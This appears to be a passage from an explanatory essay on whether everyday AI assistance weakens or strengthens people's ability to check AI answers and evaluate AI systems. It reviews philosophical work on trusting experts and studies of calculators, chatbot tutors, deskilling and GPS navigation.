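# Will widespread AI assistance strengthen or weaken society's ability to judge AI?

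## What it takes to judge an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, draft documents, write software and do calculations, work that people once did themselves or took to a professional. People who hand over this work still have to decide whether the results are right. As voters, buyers and officials, they also have to decide how far to trust the systems and the companies that sell them. People disagree about whether widespread AI assistance makes a society better or worse at these decisions, partly because the word "judge" covers several abilities.

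A parent might ask a chatbot how much liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a feverish two-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms. The chatbot answers 7.5 millilitres and shows its working: 15 milligrams per kilogram makes 180 milligrams, and the syrup contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey report, found that Americans use chatbots to reach their own diagnoses and to understand lab results, and that nearly all who do so find the information helpful. But people can find an answer helpful even when it is wrong, and the parent needs the correct dose.

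To check the dose, the parent can easily redo the multiplication and read the syrup's strength on the label. The strength matters because manufacturers also sell a syrup with 250 milligrams in 5 millilitres, and 7.5 millilitres of that would be about double the intended dose. The parent cannot work out the figure of 15 milligrams per kilogram at home, because it rests on trials and on long experience of what the drug does to the liver. They can compare it with the package leaflet or ring a pharmacist, but either way they have to trust somebody else.

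The parent needs two kinds of check to judge this one short reply. Redoing the sum is a direct check, in which the parent examines the work itself. Ringing the pharmacist is an indirect check, which relies on evidence about the source of an answer, such as its track record, its interests or whether others agree.

Even if the dose is right, the parent still knows very little about whether the chatbot is safe for medical questions in general, or as able as its maker advertises. Those claims are about how the system behaves across many questions from many people, and a single user sees only a small share of its answers. If a chatbot gets one answer in 100 wrong, someone who asks it 50 questions has about a 60% chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of never meeting an error. A user would need roughly 300 correct answers in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and would have to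 be able to recognise every mistake. Checking an answer and evaluating a system also take different skills. A pharmacist who spots every wrong dose may have no idea whether a company's safety claims are true, and an auditor may know a system's error rate precisely without knowing anything about paracetamol.

### Depending on other people's knowledge

Tired parents trust the pharmacist, and the philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that everyone in a complex society depends on others in this way for most of what they believe. A layperson often has no evidence for a claim, only good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Experts depend on others too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, collecting the data perhaps another 50, and one of the groups that analysed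 the results spent about 60 more. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the article was obtained. A physicist working alone would have finished long after the result was obsolete.

Hardwig concluded that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. In his view, a layperson who accepts someone as an expert may raise objections but has to let the expert judge them, unless there is reason to suspect the expert's interests or honesty.

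Hardwig's account is awkward to apply to AI. He required the chain of appeals to end with someone who holds the evidence, so if the pharmacist looked up the dose with the same chatbot, the parent's phone call added nothing. He also counted people as experts because they had carried out sustained inquiry. A chatbot's maker trains it on the written results of other people's inquiries, and it is far from obvious that this amounts to sustained inquiry by the chatbot.

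### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought Hardwig was too quick to call such trust "blind", because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to believe that one expert knows more than another. Goldman's definition of an expert is also easier for a machine to meet, if we set aside whether a chatbot has beliefs. It requires a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. Goldman asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence that might help. A chatbot user often has only one source and must look for a second.

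Arguments come first on the list. Goldman divided the statements in an expert's case into esoteric ones, whose truth a novice cannot establish, and exoteric ones, whose truth a novice can. In the chatbot's reply, the figure of 15 milligrams per kilogram is esoteric and the arithmetic is exoteric. Even a novice who cannot check the premises can notice that one side rebuts every point while the other rebuts none, and Goldman accepted this as some sign of superior knowledge. He was warier of quickness and smoothness, since well-coached witnesses have both. These qualities are nearly worthless as signs of a chatbot's knowledge, because its prose is prompt and fluent whether the content is right or wrong, and a user can get an equally fluent case for the opposite answer by asking for it. Step-by-step working remains useful because the user can check the exoteric steps directly.

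Agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it looks, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Let H be a claim and let X and Y be two sources that both endorse it. What X's endorsement is worth depends on how much likelier X is to endorse H if H is true than if it is false. Y's endorsement then multiplies that ratio by a further factor:

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false)

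If Y always repeats X, both probabilities are 1 and the factor is 1, so Y adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person asks two chatbots about a claim that has an even chance of being true. The first chatbot endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its endorsement raises the chance to 75%. Agreement from an equally accurate and independent second chatbot would raise it to 90%. But companies train their chatbots on much of the same text, so the mistakes may overlap. If the second chatbot agrees with 95% of the true claims the first endorses and 70% of the false ones, its agreement raises the chance to only about 80%. Checking a chatbot against a web page that someone produced with the same chatbot could help even less.

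Goldman's third kind of evidence is appraisal by people in a position to rate the experts, including degrees and licences. AI systems have rough equivalents in exam marks, benchmark scores (results on standard sets of test questions), outside audits and regulators' approvals. But an exam mark is weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A medical licence is informative partly because people who can pass the exam usually have other abilities it doesn't test, such as noticing that a child is too ill for advice over the phone. A chatbot with the same mark may not have them.

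Interests and biases matter less for the parent's dose than for claims about AI. The maker of a chatbot gains nothing from a wrong dose and a good deal from a reputation for ability and safety. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors came to unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He worried more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because then the novice who asks around hears the same slant from everyone. That worry fits AI rather well, as many of the people who understand the systems best work for the companies that build them. (Critics can have interests too, for instance as competitors.)

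That leaves track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can score answers they could not initially judge, because a claim can change from esoteric (only experts can judge it) to exoteric (anyone can check it). Ordinary people today cannot say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell whether it is running again.

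An AI system's track record is easy to check in some respects. People can see whether its code runs and whether its forecasts come true, and testers can ask it thousands of questions in an afternoon, far more than they could ask a doctor. But companies replace their models every few months, so a good record may belong to an earlier model, and success on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Private experience is a poor substitute for proper testing. If a child's fever goes down after a dose that an AI recommended, it would probably have gone down after a somewhat wrong dose too, or after none. Non-experts can check some safety claims only after an accident has happened.

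### Vigilance

Nobody checks five kinds of evidence for every claim they hear. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposed that humans have a set of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation with less effort. Some are for judging whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and others are for judging the content. This vigilance is compatible with trust, just as people can walk through a crowded street without fear because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

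Vigilance towards content takes little effort because understanding a sentence already calls up related beliefs, and people notice a clash. Someone who believes Gil is a doctor and then hears that Gil is 22 will doubt one or the other. A parent who has given children's medicine before would question an answer of 75 millilitres, but one with no idea of the usual amount might not. This kind of checking depends on knowledge people already have, which matters a great deal if AI changes what they bother to learn.

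Sperber and colleagues were more pessimistic about whole populations, where a reputation can spread because it is already widespread. They did consider one machine, the Google search engine, and found that people did not rely on it blindly. People adopted it because it worked, and although they looked at the top results first, they were still as vigilant as usual about the pages they opened. AI summaries change this, because a reader who stops at the summary never opens the pages. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults come across such summaries at least sometimes.

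### Cognitive offloading and three different abilities

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing mental work to something outside the head. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as physical action that makes a task easier by changing what it demands of the mind. Examples include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. Asking a chatbot goes further, because its answer can take the place of a decision, whereas a reminder stores one that its owner has already made.

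People offload more when the task would otherwise be mentally demanding, but their decision also depends on how capable they think they are. Risko and Gilbert pointed out that people can misjudge their own ability and so offload at the wrong times. A parent who wrongly believes the dose calculation is too hard gives up a direct check they could have done.

Many adults now offload tasks to AI, though often only occasionally. Pew found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Gallup's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports from a February survey that half of employed US adults use AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 28% use it a few times a week or more, including 13% who use it daily.

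To see how AI assistance affects people, we have to distinguish how well they perform with the tool, how well they perform without it (their unaided performance), and how well they can tell when it is wrong. Unaided performance can fall while the other two rise. Imagine a nurse who calculates 1,000 doses a year with an AI tool that gets 20 of them wrong. In the first year, the nurse catches and corrects 5 of the 20 errors, so 985 doses are right. Without the tool, the nurse would have got 950 right. Two years later, the nurse is out of practice at arithmetic and would get only 900 right without the tool. But the nurse has learned that the tool makes mistakes with labels that give the strength per 10 millilitres, and now catches 15 of the 20 errors, so 995 doses are right.

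Counting the errors that the nurse catches is not enough, because a nurse who distrusted every answer would catch them all. Discernment accounts for this because it is the rate at which people accept a source's correct answers minus the rate at which they accept its wrong ones. If the nurse always accepts the correct answers, discernment rises from 25 percentage points (100 minus 75) to 75 (100 minus 25).

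Now suppose the maker improves the tool until it gets only 2 doses in 1,000 wrong, and the nurse stops checking. Patients then get 998 correct doses, the best result yet, but the nurse's discernment is zero. A hospital that tracked only correct doses would not notice the problem. Tests of how well people perform without AI have a different limitation, because they are evidence of how well people judge AI only to the extent that checking its work requires the skill being tested.

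### Two opposed expectations

The case that AI will weaken judgement starts with lost practice. People who hand over a task do it less, so they forget how to do it or, like many students who use chatbots for coursework, may never properly learn. They then lose the ability to check the AI's work directly, along with some of the background knowledge that helps them notice when an answer conflicts with what they know. People may also check less because they rarely find errors. When a tool is right 98 times in 100, a person who checks every answer finds nothing wrong 98 times in 100, and most people would probably stop checking. The more accurate the tool, the stronger the temptation to stop. If pharmacists lose skills and check less, as parents might, the indirect checks get worse too.

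People who expect AI to strengthen judgement can accept that some skills will fade but deny that judgement depended much on them. Hardwig's laypeople could never check most of what they believed. A parent who used to follow the label without understanding it can now ask, at any hour, where the 15 milligrams comes from, what happens at twice the dose and which official page to compare. Regular users also run into mistakes and may learn where to expect them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), another Pew survey report, found that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. People can also use AI to check claims, by having it find the original source or write a proof that a much simpler program then verifies.

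The surveys do not favour either side much. Haner's respondents reported the errors they noticed, or thought they noticed, so the figure leaves out the wrong answers that people accept. Kemp (2026) found in a later Gallup report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, that people who often use AI on the job now spend less time searching and writing, but that most of them notice no difference in how much mental effort their work takes. An optimist could conclude that effort has moved from producing answers to judging them. It could equally be that people search less, therefore compare less, and do not feel the difference.

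## What people learn when a tool does part of the practice

Experiments can help show whether people who use AI have stopped making an effort or have only moved it elsewhere, which researchers cannot tell from surveys. A researcher can let people practise with a tool, then take it away and see what they have learned.

Practice builds skill partly because it is hard. People remember a method better when they have to recall it or work it out than when they read it in a finished solution, although reading often feels more productive. Learning researchers call obstacles that help people learn "desirable difficulties", and *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI assistant can remove them.

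A child learning to subtract 1/3 from 5/6 has to notice that the denominators differ, rewrite 1/3 as 2/6, subtract to get 3/6 and simplify that to 1/2. If a chatbot supplies "1/2", the worksheet is correct but the child has practised none of these steps. If the chatbot only suggests writing both fractions in sixths, the child still has to convert 1/3, subtract and simplify. An engineering student who mastered fractions years ago loses very little by asking for the answer in the middle of a harder problem.

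So cognitive offloading should do the most harm when people have a tool do what they are trying to learn. Failing to learn a skill is different from deskilling, which means losing a skill through disuse, though researchers often use the word for both.

### Calculators

In *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 research reports and found that using a calculator alongside ordinary teaching improved the average pupil's work with paper and pencil, both in plain exercises and in problem solving. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills.

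Children of that age are still learning multiplication and long division, so they may have let the tool do the practice they needed. The result may also be a fluke, because a review that looks at a dozen grades separately is more likely to find an odd result in one of them by chance.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement...*, Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies. When pupils could use calculators in lessons and in the test, they got better at both computation and problem solving. When pupils had to take the test without calculators, the results were mixed, but Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered their skills.

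It makes sense that the type of test matters so much. Suppose a school has to take 310 pupils on a trip in buses with 40 seats. A pupil who knows to divide 310 by 40 and round up, but who makes a mistake in one long division out of five, will get about 80% of such questions right on paper and nearly all of them right with a calculator. The pupil knows the same amount in both tests, but only the paper test measures unaided performance. Supporters and critics of calculators could therefore both cite accurate results from the same classroom.

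Ellington also called for more research on whether pupils kept their skills after the lessons ended. Nearly all of the research on chatbots has the same gap.

### Are chatbots like calculators?

People often respond to worries about chatbots by pointing to calculators. Parents and teachers feared that calculators would stop children from learning arithmetic, but studies mostly did not find this harm. That is a fair reason to be wary of plausible stories about lost practice. Whether it should also reassure us about chatbots depends on why calculators did so little harm.

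Part of the reason is probably that schools taught the basics by hand. The pupils in Hembree and Dessart's review used calculators in addition to traditional teaching, and a teacher could have them put the calculators away to do long division. Nobody controls whether a child with a phone starts writing essays before or after finding a chatbot that writes them.

Calculators also do only the arithmetic. For the school trip, a calculator gives 7.75. The pupil still has to read the question, decide to divide, and realise that three quarters of a bus means one more bus. A chatbot given the same question replies that the school needs eight buses. Pupils can therefore hand over all the steps that a calculator left to them, and they can hand over a history essay or a computer program in the same way.

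Calculators are also more reliable than chatbots. A calculator is almost never wrong unless someone presses the wrong key, and a rough estimate catches most of those mistakes, although many students didn't notice when LaCour and colleagues gave them a calculator rigged to produce false results. Chatbots have become much better at school mathematics, but they still make mistakes across a wide range of subjects, and those mistakes can look as sensible as the right answer.

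Unlike the other two conditions, a tool's reliability doesn't protect learning, because a pupil who copies a right answer practises no more than one who copies a wrong answer. But reliability does make losing a skill matter less. Hardly anyone needs to check a calculator's long division, so an adult who has forgotten how to do it by hand can manage without it. People do need to check chatbots' answers, and someone who never learned the subject has one less way to do so.

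The calculator studies are decent evidence that a tool can do part of a task without much harm when students use it in a classroom under a teacher, but weak evidence about a tool that can do the whole task at home.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial closest to the calculator studies. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems.

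The researchers assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Some also had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The rest had a tutor version of the same chatbot, with hidden instructions to give hints but not the answer. Those instructions also included the correct solution and the teachers' notes on common mistakes.

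During practice, the textbook classes earned 28% of the marks. The plain-chatbot classes scored 14 percentage points higher than that, and the tutor classes 36 points higher. On the exam, the textbook classes earned 32%, the tutor classes did about the same, and the plain-chatbot classes scored about 5 points lower. The paper's headline figure, a 17% reduction, is that gap as a share of the textbook classes' score. Pupils with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

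The most common message to the plain chatbot was "What is the answer?", which suggests that the pupils skipped the practice. They might also have learned bad methods from the plain chatbot, which was wrong far more often than the tutor. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chatbot that same question ten times for each of 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. If its errors had done the damage, pupils should have done worst on exam questions whose matching practice problem the chatbot usually got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the more common kind, and only a weak one for arithmetic errors. Skipped practice therefore explains the damage better than the chatbot's errors do.

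That affects how well the result applies today. A current model would get nearly all of these problems right, but a pupil could ask it for the answer just as easily.

The tutor more than doubled practice marks but left exam marks unchanged. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have thought both chatbots were very effective.

### Adults, fractions and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether even 15 minutes with a chatbot would affect how people work without it. In the first experiment, 354 American adults were given 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, the people who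 had used it solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

Most of that gap may not be real. To exclude people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They also dropped people who failed an attention check. But people with a chatbot could solve three problems without being able to do fractions. The control group shrank from 163 to 120 (26%), while the AI group shrank from 191 to 185 (3%). The study therefore partly compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that still had them.

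Liu and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. Everyone now did three easy problems before the chatbot appeared, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, which disappeared when the AI group's chatbot did. This time the two groups lost about the same share of people, 12% and 13%. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, so the gap fell from 17 points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not.

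A third experiment, which used reading questions from practice material for the SAT (an American college entrance test), found a larger gap, 76% against 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions, 8% against 1%. Only 168 people remained after exclusions.

Participants in these experiments earned nothing extra for right answers and lost nothing by skipping, so their scores depend on their willingness to try as well as their ability. Liu and colleagues regard that as part of the finding. They suggest that after a few instant answers, ordinary effort starts to feel unreasonably slow, and that people who don't struggle with problems never find out what they are capable of. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not test them directly, and the researchers do not know whether the effect lasts even an hour.

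They also asked the AI group in the second experiment how it had used the chatbot. The 61% who mostly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These results fit the story of the child and the fractions well. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who ask for hints may be keener or better at mathematics.

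The remaining 12%, who said they never used the chatbot, are a reason to take that worry seriously. They solved 89% of the final problems, while the control group, which didn't use a chatbot either, solved 77%. Since neither group used AI, the people who ignored the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The groups didn't differ significantly on the three easy problems at the beginning, but three easy problems are a weak test. If good students avoided the chatbot, weaker ones may have asked it for answers, and then the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints would overstate the effect of asking for answers.

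### Programmers who have to find the bug

Fractions matter only indirectly for judging AI, but *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested skills that people need to check an AI's work. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half of them had a chatbot that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding the concepts, because someone who supervises an AI programmer needs these skills, and it left out writing code.

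The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The AI group was about two minutes faster, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI got more debugging practice because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. They had not preregistered the breakdown by question type, and each type had only a few questions, so I would be cautious about the ranking of question types and put more weight on the overall gap.

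Unlike the Turkish pupils, these programmers seem to have had some idea of how much they were learning. Those who worked without AI reported learning more, and they had in fact learned more.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles. Four people had the chatbot write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Four who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code were the slowest and averaged 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. Two let the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they had the highest average, 86%. Results from such small groups can suggest what to test next, but they can't show that one style causes better learning, for the same reason as with the hint-seekers.

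In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. In another, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment site and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online but only asked people not to use outside help. If some used it anyway, the real difference between the groups could be larger or smaller than the published one, depending on which group cheated more.

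Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The result was not obviously convenient for Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and itself publicised the study.

### Logic puzzles and a price on help

Researchers can get around self-selection by changing how tempting the help is. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 American graduates puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. Participants worked alone for eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a help button, then alone again for eight. Each press revealed the right place for one object and deducted a fraction of a point. The deduction was small for one group and almost twice as large for another. The "AI" was a simulation that never made a mistake.

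People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap as when it was expensive. From the first phase to the last, people without a help button improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is what one would expect if help displaces practice, but a gap as large as the one between cheap help and none would occur by chance nearly one time in ten, even in a test that looks only for a difference in the expected direction. All the groups were equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group was slower, taking 112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92 for people who had never had the button.

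Participants who chose to press the button did worse afterwards than everyone who had not, but again nobody had assigned them to press it. Wu and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that accounted for how good each person was at the start. In that model, improvement was connected, though only just, with the share of time a person spent thinking before asking for help, and not with the number of requests. An extra minute of thinking alone, out of the 20, went with answers that were about 1.5% more accurate and 2.5% faster in the final phase. If that holds up, someone who asks for a lot of help after trying hard may lose nothing.

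### The brain-scan study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) received the most press attention of these studies but is one of the least informative. Fifty-four people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed weaker connections between brain areas, and most of them could not quote correctly from an essay they had just written. Only 18 people returned for the session that might show a lasting effect, in which the groups swapped tools. Liu and colleagues list the study among those with small samples. Stankovic and colleagues, in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also objected to the analysis of the brain recordings and to inconsistencies in the results. It is hardly surprising that people's brains do less when they hand over the writing. The failure to quote is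 more interesting, but it may only mean that people don't remember sentences they didn't write.

### Help that leaves the work to the learner

Chatbots may still be able to teach. Before most of these trials, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) tested ChatGPT's hints against a human tutor's on 274 people practising algebra and statistics. People given ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than people given no help, while people given the tutor's hints did not. The two hint groups did not differ significantly from each other.

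Hints work only if people put up with them. Maier and colleagues note that a chatbot that refuses to give answers can discourage weaker learners, and that anyone can switch to one that gives them. They tried to change what people ask for. In August 2026 they had 704 adults in Britain practise ten fraction problems and then do six more without help. One group had no AI. The others had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked. After each problem, some participants saw a short note that described how they had just used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for in their own understanding. A language model wrote the notes from each person's chat log, and the notes did not tell anyone to ask for less.

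The notes roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a complete answer on a given problem. On the final test, people who had seen the notes solved about 65% of the problems, compared with about 60% for people who had the assistant without them. This evidence is promising but weak. Maier and colleagues tested only for an improvement, as they had said in advance they would, and the ordinary 95% confidence interval for the effect on test scores just includes zero. Some of the gap also comes from participants who had no notes but earned points for avoiding help. They used the assistant less but scored lowest, at 58%.

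The group with no AI also scored 65%. The notes seem to have offset a loss without producing a gain, much like the tutor in Turkey.

There may have been no loss to cancel. People who had the assistant with neither notes nor points solved 62%, which is not significantly different from 65%. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask for an answer may have been enough of a nuisance to protect people. Fewer than 40% ever asked for one, whereas 61% of the AI users in Liu and colleagues' second experiment used the chatbot mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues could be right, but they planned their trial to detect an effect 50% larger than the one in that experiment, so it could easily have missed an effect of the same size.

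The timing of the help could matter as well. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 American adults to play city council members deciding on a settlement offered by a company that had polluted the water. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending their decision, using seven documents of varying quality, including a government brochure and a campaign group's pamphlet. A chatbot that had all seven documents was available for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

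| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

People who had 10 minutes did better with the chatbot at the start than at the end. Among people who had 30 minutes, those who began on their own did better, but no two groups differed by more than chance might produce, so the apparent harm from early access is only a trend. Zhi and colleagues are confident, however, that the effect of timing depends on how long people have.

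Some other results favour late access more clearly. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the settlement, then added arguments in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who had the chatbot throughout could later summarise about two of the seven documents, compared with three for those without it. Reading first and then asking a chatbot for the other side looks like a sensible habit, and it is one of the few arrangements in this research that beat working without AI on any measure.

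### Three tutoring trials that disagree

A 15-minute experiment with participants recruited online may not show what students learn over a school year. Three larger trials from 2026 followed students in real courses, and their results conflict.

Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and is more than students there typically gain in a year. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online site for lessons and practice, with a built-in AI tutor. The gains were small and looked similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026), led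 by a different Liu from the one who ran the fraction experiments, compared sections of the same courses at a US university, across 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

The Tennessee result is the easiest to explain, because students seldom opened the tutor. It shows that making a tutor available does not get children to use it, but it does not show what would happen if they did.

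The results from Sierra Leone and the American university are harder to reconcile. In Sierra Leone teachers led the sessions, which may have kept students working on the problems, as the hidden instructions did in Turkey. What the tutor replaces may also matter. A student with few other sources of help may gain a lot from a patient explanation, while an undergraduate may use the same tool instead of reading, going to office hours or struggling with a problem set. These explanations are guesses, because the trials differ in country, age, tutor, subject and outcome, and any of these differences could explain the results. Google also makes the tutor that did best, which is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the trial, though not a reason to reject the result.

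The stronger students in Sierra Leone gained the most. In the British fractions trial, people who doubted they could do the task without AI were more likely to ask for complete answers. If both patterns are general, AI help will do the least for the learning of people who start out behind, even when it improves their homework the most. The Turkish trial partly fits this, since both chatbots narrowed the spread of marks during practice but not on the exam.

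### Do learners get worse at judging AI?

Almost none of these researchers tested how well people can check a tool's answers. They measured unaided performance, which is probably a fair guide to that ability in debugging. It is a worse guide for the bus problem, because a pupil can check that eight buses have 320 seats and seven have only 280 without doing any long division.

The Turkish data include some evidence of how pupils responded to wrong answers. Bastani and colleagues estimate that, during practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored about 36 percentage points higher than textbook pupils on problems the chatbot always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where it always made a logical error. Many of them presumably copied the wrong answer, even though practice marks counted towards their grades. This indicates how well pupils judged the chatbot while they were learning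 with it, but not whether using it made them worse judges. To test that, researchers would have had to show the same wrong answers to the textbook classes.

After the essay, Zhi and colleagues asked their council members to rate whether each document was trustworthy, which is close to the kind of indirect check that people need for AI. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout rated 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for those without it. But the researchers counted "I didn't read this" and "I don't know" as wrong answers, so the chatbot users may have judged the documents they read just as well and read fewer of them. The difference is also modest, and the researchers themselves advise caution about it.

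Maier and colleagues tested whether their notes made people better at predicting their own test scores, or more confident about right answers than wrong ones. They found no significant difference on either measure, although the notes had changed what people asked the assistant for.

Researchers could easily design a direct test. Two groups would study a subject for a term, one with a chatbot and one without, and then both would judge the same mixture of correct and incorrect AI answers. Comparing their accuracy would show whether learning with the chatbot had made people worse at judging it. It might have made them better, because they would have seen many of its mistakes.

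## How unused skills fade: satellite navigation, medicine and flying

People who have done a job for years can lose skills that the pupils in Turkey and the programmers new to Trio never had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on non-AI automated accounting software for more than a decade. When they lost access to the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

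Deskilling may be easier to repair than a failure to learn, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. It is also harder to demonstrate. Researchers have to test the same people without the tool, before they start using it and again later, and compare them with a group that never got it. Suppose doctors find a disease in 30% of patients before their hospital buys an AI system, and a year later in 25% of the patients they examine without it. If the rate at a hospital without AI fell from 30% to 26% in the same year, perhaps because healthier patients were coming in, the AI would explain only one point of the five-point drop. Ideally, the researchers would then remove the tool for good and test everyone again, since doctors who had merely stopped trying should recover quickly.

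### Satellite navigation

Someone who walks from a station to a friend's flat can learn the way by building a mental map, in which the church is north of the station and the river runs behind both. They can also memorise a series of turns, such as left at the church and right at the bank. With a mental map, they can work out another way when roadworks block a street. Memorised turns take less thought but are useless from a different starting point. Building a map depends on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is also important for remembering events, while learning a series of turns depends on the caudate nucleus, which is involved in habits. Following spoken directions from a GPS (satellite navigation) device is similar to following memorised turns, except that the person doesn't have to memorise them.

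*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) summarises an experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) in which people walked six routes. Some used GPS, some used maps, and some walked without help after an experimenter had led them along the route once. At the end of each route, the GPS users were worse than those the experimenter had led at pointing back to the start and drawing the way they had come. This shows that the GPS users learned these six routes less well, but not that GPS had made anyone worse at learning routes in general.

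Dahmani and Bohbot looked for that more general loss in 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. They estimated how many hours each person had used GPS in total, then tested them in virtual mazes without it. In one maze, 12 paths led out from a central platform, with mountains, trees and pyramids in the distance. People saw the paths two at a time and had to learn which one led to an object. They could learn that the correct path lay just beside the pyramids, or learn to go left whenever they saw the pyramids. The researchers then paired each path with its neighbour on the other side, so that people who had learned to "go left" would choose the wrong path.

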